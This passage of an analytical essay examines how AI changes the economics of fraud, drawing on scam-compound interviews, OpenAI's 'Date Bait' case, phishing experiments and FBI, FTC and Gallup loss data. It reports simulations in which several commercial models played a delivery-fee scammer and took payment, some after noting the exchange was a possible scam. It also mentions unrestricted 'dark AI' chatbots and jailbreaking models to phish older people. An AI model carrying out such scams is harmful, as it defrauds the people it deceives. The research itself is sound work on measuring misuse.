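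In one of Carlini's experiments, a model navigated a real bank's website and sent $500 to an address the researchers had chosen, at a cost of about $3. But the researchers noted that a thief could not have used the attack against that bank, because it asks customers to confirm a transfer to a new recipient by a second method.

AI may also do little to increase what each victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts about ransomware attacks on firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. They largely agreed that what a firm pays depends more on its finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. These were judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that AI changes c in the break-even condition more than it changes V.

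### Competition for the same victims

The swindler in the town had no competitors. If others can join him, they will keep arriving until the average approach only just covers its cost. Suppose their total takings stay the same however many swindlers there are. At 5 cents an approach, a person expected to yield $10 will attract about 200 approaches, a person expected to yield $1 about 20, and a person expected to yield 10 cents about two. The town receives 560,000 approaches, and the swindlers spend the whole $28,000 they take on making them. The victims lose as much as they did to the single swindler, even though none of the swindlers now makes a profit.

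This is *saturation*, and in its simplest form it limits what offenders earn without reducing the harm they do. It can reduce the harm if people who hear from 200 swindlers stop believing any stranger, which lowers q. Saturation also discourages newcomers, who can see that existing swindlers earn little. Gangs compete for money mules and other ways of moving payments too. If more gangs look for mules because conversation is cheaper, the mules can charge more, and they receive part of what the gangs saved by using AI.

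Hughes and colleagues treat saturation as one of the hard limits on the growth of any kind of cybercrime. They found AI mainly in schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search-result manipulation, and in some romance scams. Many of these schemes earn little and depend on volume. They also found encouraging signs that saturation and the safeguards in commercial models were keeping new forms of harm from growing.

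### What criminologists know about opportunity

The break-even condition assumes that people respond to costs. Criminologists tested a similar idea long before LLMs, because many of their colleagues believed that crime had deep-seated causes, such as a bad upbringing, and that a determined offender would always find a way to commit it.

*Routine activity theory* holds that a theft or an assault needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. The guardian is seldom a police officer and more often a neighbour or doorman who happens to be there. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, point out that crime can therefore rise even if offenders become no more numerous or motivated. Felson, who helped originate the theory, and Clarke say that no other theory accounts as well for the growth of burglary on both sides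 of the Atlantic in the 1960s and 1970s. More women had taken full-time jobs, which left homes empty during the day. Household electronics had also become light enough to carry, and the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

The test of opportunity as a cause of crime is whether crime changes when opportunity does and motives do not. Felson and Clarke also argue that opportunity is a root cause because no crime can happen without it, but that proves little by itself, since the same is true of oxygen.

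Their example of fake coins on the London Underground is more persuasive. Any schoolboy could wrap a 10p coin in silver foil and use it as a 50p in a ticket machine. At the peak, the machines took in nearly 95,000 of these a month. After the Underground modified the machines, fake pound coins appeared, and officials feared that the same people had moved on to them. But making a fake pound required copper pipe, solder and some skill in metalwork. There were never as many as 3,500 a month, and they turned up at different stations from the foil-wrapped coins.

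The best-known case is motorcycle theft in West Germany. The government required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but riders who ignored the law faced no penalty until police began issuing on-the-spot fines in August 1980. The law was meant to save lives, but it also made stealing a motorcycle on impulse harder, because a thief without a helmet would attract attention.

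*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that motorcycle thefts in West Germany did not fall until fines for riding without a helmet began. Thefts then fell every year, and by 1986 the number per registered motorcycle was less than 40% of its 1980 level. Other kinds of theft rose by 21% in the same period, so the drop was not part of a general decline in theft. London recorded 24% fewer motorcycle thefts in the year after its helmet law took effect in 1973, and surveys in the Netherlands showed a similar drop. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reported the same effect in Madras.

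The obvious objection is displacement. If the thieves merely switched to cars and bicycles, the law moved crime around without preventing any. Felson and Clarke give the German figures:

| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

By 1986 there were about 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts a year than in 1980, and only about 6,000 more car thefts. Even if every extra car theft replaced a motorcycle theft, displacement would account for only 6% of the fall. Bicycle thefts also fell, although changes in insurance and better locks may explain some of that.

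By 1983, car thefts had risen by 18,000, about half the fall in motorcycle thefts, and bicycle thefts had risen by even more. Some thieves may well have switched to cars or bicycles at first. But after 1983 all three kinds of theft fell together, which displacement cannot explain.

A Dutch government review of 55 studies of displacement, which Felson and Clarke cite, found no displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33. Displacement did occur when Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, as thieves stole more of the older cars without them.

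This research supports the cost view of AI most strongly for casual offenders. Mayhew and colleagues expected the helmet law to have little effect on people who stole motorcycles to sell them, because a professional would bring a helmet. They thought it had mostly stopped joyriders and people who wanted a ride home. A romance-baiting syndicate is more like the professional and would probably survive a small rise in costs. The German thieves who gave up are more like the X users who stopped asking Grok for pictures when the feature moved behind a paywall.

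The helmet law also made a crime harder to commit, whereas AI makes crimes easier. The shrinking of televisions is better evidence of what happens when a crime becomes easier, but it is only a correlation over time. Cheating someone out of her savings also takes more persistence than riding off on a stolen motorcycle, so fewer people may be ready to commit fraud once it becomes easy.

### When a change of degree becomes a change of kind

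In *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that AI will mostly do things that people already do, but with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and that "changes in degree can become changes in kind". High-speed trading, for example, is fundamentally different from trading by people, and he suggests that millions of AI-run accounts could change propaganda in a similar way. He applies the same argument to the cost of lawsuits. Suing someone is expensive, so it shows that the person suing is serious. If it became free, it would no longer show that, and the courts would have far more cases than they could handle.

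In the imaginary town, a gradual fall in cost has a sudden effect. As the cost of an approach falls from 99 cents to 11 cents, the swindler keeps writing to the same 10,000 people. At 9 cents, he starts writing to the other 90,000 too. Until then they had been safe without taking any precautions, because writing to them would not have been profitable. Real people vary more gradually than the three groups in the example, so a real change would be less abrupt, but many people would still lose a protection they may not have known they had.

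The usual reply is that other stages still limit most crime. Squire's delivery-fee scam cost pennies in simulation, but a real one needs a marketplace listing, an account that moderators don't delete, and a way to move the money. If these stages cost a dollar per person approached, the 90,000 people worth 10 cents each to a scammer remain unprofitable to target, even if conversation is free. The reply is strong for fraud as long as banks and marketplaces keep these stages expensive.

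The need to collect money without being caught limits blackmailers, but not people whose abuse needs no payment. Someone who uses AI to send a stranger a thousand different threats doesn't need a money mule, and writing the threats may have been most of the work before AI.

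## What a scam costs to run

How much AI can save a scammer depends on how much of the work is writing and talking, and outsiders rarely know that share. They know most about the *romance-baiting scam*, in which a stranger builds an emotional relationship with someone over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

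Criminal syndicates often run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia that have dormitories alongside the offices and that many of the workers cannot leave. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that former captives sketched and staff numbers that its personnel office confirmed. The estimate that 87% of the workforce handles conversations comes from this division, where those workers made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the computers and managed everyone else.

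### The stages and who does them

*First contact* is mass messaging. Workers pretend to have texted a wrong number, or approach people through dating and social media profiles. In the first few exchanges they find out about the target's job, family and investments, and they drop anyone who has little money, seldom answers or stays suspicious. Fortune (2025) reports that workers often do this for 12 to 16 hours a day.

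Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, smuggled out records of his work. In one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). That is more than 1,600 a day, but he chatted with only a little over 100 on a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 probably never got past the first messages. A greeting takes seconds to write, but reaching people requires accounts, which platforms close, and the identities behind a profile often cost the gang $70 to $100.

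*Trust-building* takes the most labour, because somebody has to keep up every conversation daily for weeks or months. Workers follow scripts and play invented characters. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it. Koorimannil's bosses gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. Working hours and languages limit this stage, and a language model can extend both.

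*Extraction* begins when the victim trusts her new friend. The low-level worker must then hand her over to a senior operator, who directs her to a fake trading site. She sees invented profits and can often withdraw a small sum, which persuades her to invest more. When she tries to take out the rest, the operator invents fees and account problems until she has nothing left or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

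The site is cheap; one former captive said a copy cost a little over $200. Skilled people are harder to find. This stage is short, and a clumsy operator can waste weeks of other people's work, so the syndicates leave it to their best staff. Insiders made this point throughout the 145 interviews, including those who described heavy use of AI in the earlier stages.

*Laundering* moves the money through long chains of transactions until the syndicate can spend it. The same senior group handles it, and insiders considered it too important to automate. Scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years. But the gangs depend on outside suppliers, which can disappear. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) describes how trading effectively stopped in December 2025 on the public Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace closely associated with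 the scam industry.

So AI could in principle take over the work of most of the staff, but not the stages when money changes hands. The senior operators would then become the bottleneck.

### What AI already does in the compounds

From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it mainly to translate, to make messages sound fluent or upper-class, and to draft replies from the conversation so far. A worker copied the victim's message into the chatbot and copied the answer back. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as a trial in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model that ran the whole trust-building stage or a whole scam.

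Much of this use cost the syndicates little or nothing. A former forced worker at KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, told The Japan Times that many people around him used a free version of ChatGPT.

Software companies also sell tools built on commercial models. Di Girolamo, an analyst at the non-profit C4ADS, studied two sets used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translated conversations in more than 100 languages. The other let a worker handle chats on 15 platforms from one screen, with automated replies and a system for passing victims between scammers. Buyers of these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments reported by ABC News. That figure doesn't show how much of the money they made because of the software.

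Another program from the second supplier took random screenshots of employees' computers and used AI to report on their behaviour. Di Girolamo thinks scam bosses probably used it to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. If so, AI made it cheaper to supervise captives as well as to write messages, and both savings make forced labour more profitable.

His list of targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a security guard in Poland. A syndicate would hardly have hired interpreters to reach them, but translation software made it cheap to write to them, so either side can cite the case on the question of new victims. The list shows whom he approached but not who paid.

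### Why captives were cheaper than software

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than running conversations through an *application programming interface* (API), a paid connection that lets a program send requests to a model. The evidence comes from interviews, not the syndicates' financial records, and a captive may not know what his bosses pay for software. But the interviewees included managers and AI specialists, and the claim makes economic sense.

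A syndicate that holds workers captive pays for recruitment, food, beds, guards and the protection of local officials instead of a market wage. It recovers some of that money by charging the workers inflated prices. One insider said his bosses had billed him for "breathing seaside air". Once the compound is full, making a captive type for another hour costs the syndicate almost nothing.

AI costs less than some people's labour and more than others'. A scammer working alone can save hours by having AI write his messages, while a syndicate with a thousand captives saves much less by replacing them. If the insiders are right, full automation should appeal first to people outside the compounds, who never had a workforce. That would fit the cost view's prediction of new offenders. Inside the compounds, AI has so far mostly made existing scammers faster, which fits the amplification view.

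Cheap AI can even delay the replacement of captives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a captive costs his bosses $15 a day and sends 1,000 messages, or 1.5 cents per message. A model that does the same work alone costs 3 cents per message, so they keep the captive. If they then give him a free chatbot and he sends 2,000 messages a day, each message costs 0.75 cents. The price of the model that works alone previously had to fall by half to match his cost per message, and now it has to fall by three-quarters.

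Raids on compounds could also change the comparison, by making captives more expensive. In October 2025 Myanmar's army entered KK Park and announced that it was closing it. It later bombed the compound, which was one of about 30 along the Thai border, according to Kinetz (2025). ABC News reported in June 2026 that satellite images had since shown at least 25 new compounds deeper inside Myanmar. The raids left the syndicates with the cost of new buildings but did not drive them out of the business.

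More effective raids might push the syndicates towards automation. A program needs no dormitory or guarded compound for police to find. In the invented example, raids could raise the cost of a captive's message from 0.75 cents to 3 cents. The bosses would then switch to the model, and further raids would not raise their costs. The price of automation therefore limits how much raids can reduce fraud, although freeing captives is reason enough to carry them out.

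Gressel and colleagues consider full automation of the early stages inevitable, and over their last year of research they saw more automation in first contact and the beginning of trust-building. "Inevitable" is too strong while the same technology also makes captives more productive, which gives scam operators a reason to keep using them. But if the price of models fell far enough, operators would automate these stages even without raids.

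### Whether a model can win someone's trust

Price would hardly matter if victims could tell they were talking to a machine, or if the machine were bad at making friends. The researchers therefore ran a seven-day experiment in which volunteers agreed to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was a program that ran on two commercial models. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

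Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did what the AI partner asked and about four (18%) did what the human partner asked. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

The result shows that a model could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people detecting the deception. It is much weaker evidence of how well AI would do in a scam compound. The gap in compliance amounts to about six people, nearly all from one university's community and its contacts, and another ten volunteers had dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

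The human partners in the experiment were university employees with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they fail. They also have ChatGPT, so a syndicate deciding whether to automate would be comparing a model with a captive worker who already uses one. The experiment did not test that comparison.

The request was also much smaller than a real scammer's. Installing a free app for a new friend takes a minute, whereas a victim of romance-baiting may hand over her savings. The organisers had also told the volunteers to chat every day, so the experiment could not show whether an AI can get a stranger to answer in the first place. On the other hand, the volunteers probably knew more about technology than many real victims do, so the experiment may understate the danger to those victims.

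### Sales talk at two and a half cents

Getting money by conversation can be much quicker than this. In Squire's simulated delivery-fee scam, ten current models each played a seller of free garden furniture who wants $70 for delivery, or half of it in advance. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to wary. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most about $18 in total, or 2.5 cents per payment.

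The models differed widely. xAI's Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took money in advance in 25 and usually let the buyer pay on delivery instead. Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI each got paid in about 100 of their 120. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had identified the exchange as a possible scam in its written reasoning or messages.

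These results measure how readily the models ran the scam and how much the conversation cost, not how many real people would pay. Squire had instructed every buyer to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee, and had specified what would persuade each one. A trusting buyer, for example, needed only to know where to send the money. The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, had no money of their own to lose and could not ask a friend for advice.

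The results varied greatly with the instructions. When the seller complied, three of the four characters paid in 87 to 92% of conversations. The fourth, who wanted some evidence of the seller's identity before sending money, paid in 21%. Nobody knows what share of real shoppers resembles each character, so the 61% average rests on an arbitrary mix of characters. One model also played both parts, so a high score may come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

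### How both claims about price can be true

The length of the conversation is the main reason insiders found AI too expensive despite a price of 2.5 cents per payment. Squire's typical successful sale took three turns, while a romance-baiting scam lasts for weeks. Her conversations cost about 1.5 cents each on average. If three or four turns cost that much, a romance with 30 turns a day for a month would cost about $4 per target. The true figure could be higher, because a model's fee depends on how much text it reads, and a long relationship leaves a lot of earlier conversation to read.

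Most targets never pay, so the cost per victim would be higher still. At $4 per target and one payment for every 200 targets, a syndicate would spend $800 on each victim. Squire compares the price of a conversation with what the scammer takes, and $800 is little compared with a loss of $50,000. The insiders compare it with the price of forced labour, and AI might still cost more than having captives type the same conversations.

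Gressel's insiders were also speaking in late 2024 and 2025, while Squire ran her tests in November 2026, after prices had fallen further. Her models varied in cost as much as in willingness, from less than a tenth of a cent per conversation to about four cents. The insiders had orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. That would rule out three of the four cheapest models in Squire's test, but the fourth, from the American company Nvidia, cost almost as little.

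Her price also leaves out the engineers who would build and maintain an automated system. Syndicates already employ some, but a beginner has none.

By the end of 2026, models may have become cheaper than captive workers for at least some scam work. If so, demand for captives should eventually fall, but there was little sign of that by the summer. In July 2026 the UN's International Organization for Migration warned that the industry was expanding rapidly, according to Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026). The article also reports that traffickers lure hundreds of thousands of people into such work every year.

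### Operation "Date Bait"

One gang had already automated part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI named the operation "Date Bait" and banned its accounts. The scam combined romance with a *task scam*, in which the victim pays to complete trivial tasks in the hope of a reward.

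The gang bought social media ads that led to an AI chatbot, which played a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman he was looking for. It then sent him to Telegram, where automated software and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. Once he trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Finally, the scammers invented a fee to get as much as they could in a single payment, then blocked him.

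The operation divided the work much as insiders in the compounds had described. Software made the first contact, people and software shared the middle stage, and people using ChatGPT got victims to pay. The staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write daily reports estimating how much more each victim could pay. So AI also reduced the cost of management, which a count of automated messages would not show.

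However cheap the chatbot made conversation, the gang still had to pay for advertising to find victims. OpenAI concluded that this targeted advertising was probably a key driver of engagement. The gang aimed the advertisements at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Contrary to the cost view, cheap conversation did not lead it to pursue people with little money, perhaps because each click on an advertisement still cost something.

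Judging by what they typed into ChatGPT, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Even if both are right, they do not show what the gang would have earned with human receptionists.

### Phishing emails

Phishing needs far less conversation than a romance scam. A single email has to persuade someone to click a link, so researchers can measure much of the work directly. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, divided them into four groups, sent them emails and counted who clicked.

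They also estimated how much more someone would earn from each method than from an ordinary job at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. A negative figure means the job would pay better.

| Type of email | Share who clicked | Time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2 |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 1 minute | $95 |
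| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | about 4 minutes | $37 |

The AI searched the web for information about each person and used it in the email, which cost about four cents per person. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took them 34 minutes per person. At the average wages they used, that time is worth about $20 in the United States and about $3 in Russia, so the AI was almost 500 times cheaper than American labor and nearly 80 times cheaper than Russian labor.

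The AI and the human experts had equal click rates, but the experts wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The experiment therefore shows that the AI did as well as a good general email sent to students and researchers. It doesn't show that the AI could match an expert who had studied each target. The groups were also small, with only about 25 people in each, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

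The participants also expected email, because they had signed up for a study and agreed to receive targeted marketing messages. This probably made them more likely to click. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent 268 AI-written emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. They knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within days, which may have made them more careful. The experiment included no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more effective.

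The click rate also depends heavily on the subject of the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment that sent ordinary imitation phishing emails to 7,225 American undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked on a message about a threat to their course registration. Much of the gap between 12% and 54% may therefore come from choosing a subject the recipient cares about, which people could always do without AI. AI makes it cheap to choose one for each recipient. It can also choose badly, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) notes that a wrong detail about someone's workplace can give the sender away.

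The profit estimates support the view that AI changes the cost of scams, at least on paper. On the researchers' central assumptions, expert phishing by hand pays less than an ordinary job even in Russia, while automated phishing pays far more. Someone with no captive workers and no particular skill at persuasion could make a living from it, but would first have to build the system, at an estimated cost of $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. Recovering that money would require targeting about 10,000 people. A gang could do so easily, but a beginner might not want to risk the money.

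These figures depend on how many clicks lead to money, which the researchers did not measure. They borrowed a rate of 2.35% from legitimate marketing and assumed each success was worth $136. If the rate were 0.6%, the lowest they considered, automated phishing would earn $18 an hour instead of $95, and a phisher would have to target about 54,000 people to recover the cost of the system. The calculation also leaves out the time a phisher needs to get a password or payment from someone who has clicked.

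## Whether AI has increased fraud

If cheap messages and conversation lead to more fraud, victims should be losing more money. They are, but their losses were already rising fast before ChatGPT existed. Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints, or about 2%, which accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

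### How often victims mention AI

The share varies with the type of fraud. In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as a boss or a supplier and gets a company to transfer money.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
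| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI at all. The true share of complaints involving AI could be much higher, because a victim cannot tell that a chatbot translated the message she received. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked said workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT daily, yet complaints that mention AI account for only 2% of the money lost to romance fraud.

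Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI blames most of them on syndicates in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If their workers generally used chatbots as the insiders described, AI played some part in up to a third of the losses in the FBI's total. That is about eight times the share in which victims mentioned AI.

The label can also include scams that didn't use AI. Someone who put her savings into a fake "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI, even if the scammer wrote every word himself. Such sales pitches are common enough that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has sued companies for exaggerating how much money their AI products could make for buyers.

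Reports that mention AI account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment fraud losses, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. But the gap would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI. The insiders' accounts are better evidence that victims don't notice it.

### What a survey found

Most victims never complain to a federal agency, so surveys can find frauds that the FBI misses. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). About 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which implies about 15 million victims. Another 4% said it had happened to someone else in their household.

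Gallup then asked about the household's most costly scam of the year. In 12% of these cases, the respondent said the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice). The figure is based on 472 cases and has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true share of scams in which people noticed AI could be from 7% to 17%.

Gallup's 12% is about six times the FBI's 2%, mainly because the two numbers measure different things. Gallup asked every respondent whether AI was involved, while the FBI counted complaints that mentioned it. The FBI's total also includes many complaints about threats and attempted frauds in which nobody lost money. Both figures depend on what victims noticed, and people may be more likely to suspect deepfakes now that they have heard of them.

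Estimates of total losses vary even more. Consumers sent the FTC and its partners 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the FTC's and FBI's totals would count some losses twice. Gallup estimated losses of $68 billion for the same year, with a plausible range of $33 billion to $114 billion. Allowing for unreported losses, the FTC thinks fraud may have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. These estimates are so uncertain that AI could have increased fraud by a fifth without the increase being visible in them.

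### Why involvement is not the same as cause

Even a complete record of which frauds involved AI would not show how many AI caused, because some would have happened anyway. In a hypothetical example, a syndicate defrauds 1,000 people in a year, using ChatGPT on 900 of them. Without ChatGPT, its workers would have been slower and defrauded 800 people. AI was therefore involved in 90% of the frauds but caused only 200, or 20%.

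The effect on the whole country could be even smaller. If 150 of those 200 people would otherwise have lost the same money to a rival gang, AI has added only 50 victims. The share of fraud involving AI would rise quickly in such a market, while total losses would hardly change.

AI can also cause fraud that doesn't visibly involve it. A beginner might learn how to run a scam from a chatbot and then telephone his victims himself. They would have no reason to mention AI when reporting the fraud, even though he might never have started without it.

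### Growth before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which criminals could use it. The yearly totals from the FBI and the FTC show no obvious jump at that point.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on previous year | Losses reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | over $6 billion |
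| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | over $12 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $15.9 billion |

Losses in the FBI's data grew by an average of 57% a year in 2021 and 2022, and by 27% a year from 2023 through 2025. In dollars, the average annual increase rose slightly, from about $3 billion to $3.5 billion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The pandemic pushed shopping, work and courtship online in 2020 and 2021, which may have raised the earlier growth rate, and growth might have slowed much more afterwards if scammers had not had chatbots.

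The losses in complaints that mention AI are also too small to explain the recent rise. Even if all $893 million of these losses were new in 2025 and would not have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the year's $4.3 billion increase. AI could explain the rest only if it played a large role that went unnoticed.

Experiments have found some of the largest savings from AI in phishing. Reported phishing losses rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $215.8 million in 2025, according to the FBI. That fits the prediction that cheap tailored emails would lead to more theft, but phishing made up only 1% of all reported losses. The FBI also files each complaint under a single type of crime, so a phishing email that leads to a fake investment may count as investment fraud, and small changes in how staff sort complaints could change the phishing figure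 a lot.

The FTC also found a change that AI could help explain. The number of fraud reports stayed about the same between 2023 and 2024, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive scams would cause such a rise, but so would a change in who reports, for example if people stopped reporting scams they had seen through.

### Larger losses and missing small ones

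Reported fraud losses have grown mainly because the average loss has grown. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complaints to the FBI rose by 27%, while the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. The FTC likewise attributes much of the increase in losses reported to it to people who lost $100,000 or more.

This pattern is the opposite of the one in the imaginary town, where the swindler targeted poorer people as approaches became cheaper, and the average loss fell. It suggests that most of the rise in reported losses came from frauds on people who were always worth a scammer's time. A syndicate could produce this pattern by using AI to handle a larger number of rich targets or by hiring more workers.

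However, complaints are a poor way to detect new victims who lose small amounts. Gallup found that victims had told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 3% of scams that cost less than $125, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. If AI led to a million extra frauds of $100 each, the agencies would hear about roughly 30,000 of them. These would add $3 million to a total of $15.9 billion, an increase too small to notice.

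The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, so small frauds are common. A single survey cannot show whether they have become more common.

### Other reasons for the rise

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious rival explanation. It lets a victim send a large sum abroad within minutes, and usually no bank can reverse the payment. Complaints that mention it accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of the FBI's total losses for 2025. But cryptocurrency explains the size of the losses better than their latest rise. Cryptocurrency losses grew by 22% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, which means all other losses grew by about 31%.

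Instant payments help scammers who take smaller sums. Gallup found that 42% of victims who sent the money themselves used a payment app or service such as Zelle or Cash App. Victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of all the scams in the survey.

Social media has made victims easier to find, and losses to scams there have grown faster than fraud losses overall. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) gives the increase in its title, while total losses in the FTC's data rose about fivefold over the same period. The scam compounds also supplied a large workforce that could keep conversations going for weeks without AI.

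These causes interact, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the losses. A chatbot that doubles the number of victims a worker can handle is worth more to a gang that can collect $50,000 in cryptocurrency from each one. AI has probably increased fraud somewhat, because existing gangs use it every day and say it saves them time. But nobody has measured the increase, and losses would have risen steeply without AI.

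### What criminals tell each other

If AI had made it much easier to get into crime, criminals would probably talk about it. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums and chat channels that covers more than 15 years. They first published the results in March 2026 and later added data up to 10 July.

The researchers first searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it). The search returned 808,526 discussions, 97,895 of which started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort these into 122 topics so that they could follow changes over time.

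Two researchers then read about 3,200 discussions. They chose some at random and some by topic, and used a language model to find others about vibe coding. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's selections made vibe coding look like a major activity among criminals, but the random sample showed that it was a small part of what they discussed.

Much of the early excitement was about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions. Most people who posted about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future, and hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one product, tired of the press coverage, admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

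Models helped people who could already program. They used chatbots as they had used search engines, to look up errors and write routine code, often for their legitimate jobs. Novices still did better with ready-made scripts. When one user posted instructions for using DeepSeek to disguise malware, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, security workers would have little to do.

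The researchers also looked for a trade in AI agents that could manage servers, move stolen money or otherwise run a criminal business, but found none.

### Where AI did change things

AI made the most difference in schemes that were already largely automated. Some forum users make money by building websites, pushing them up Google's search results and selling advertising on them. Their income began to fall in 2024, partly because Google had started answering questions with its own AI summaries. They responded by using language models to write far more pages, so that volume could partly make up for the lower income from each page.

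Operators of fake social media accounts used AI to make their posts less repetitive, because platforms look for repetition to detect bots. They still had to introduce the automated posts slowly and by hand to avoid bans.

Some sellers of fake romance and sexual content adopted AI too. One said he answered messages with a cloned voice and used a deepfaked video call for the most suspicious customers. Others complained that customers were turning to chatbots for romance or had become wary of anything that looked automated. Some advised charging more for conversation with a real woman. Now that imitation was cheap, victims were harder to fool and human attention was more valuable. This fits the idea of saturation.

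Few of these people were getting rich. One user estimated that if 5,000 forum members copied a scheme based on an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail, because the hard part was building an audience.

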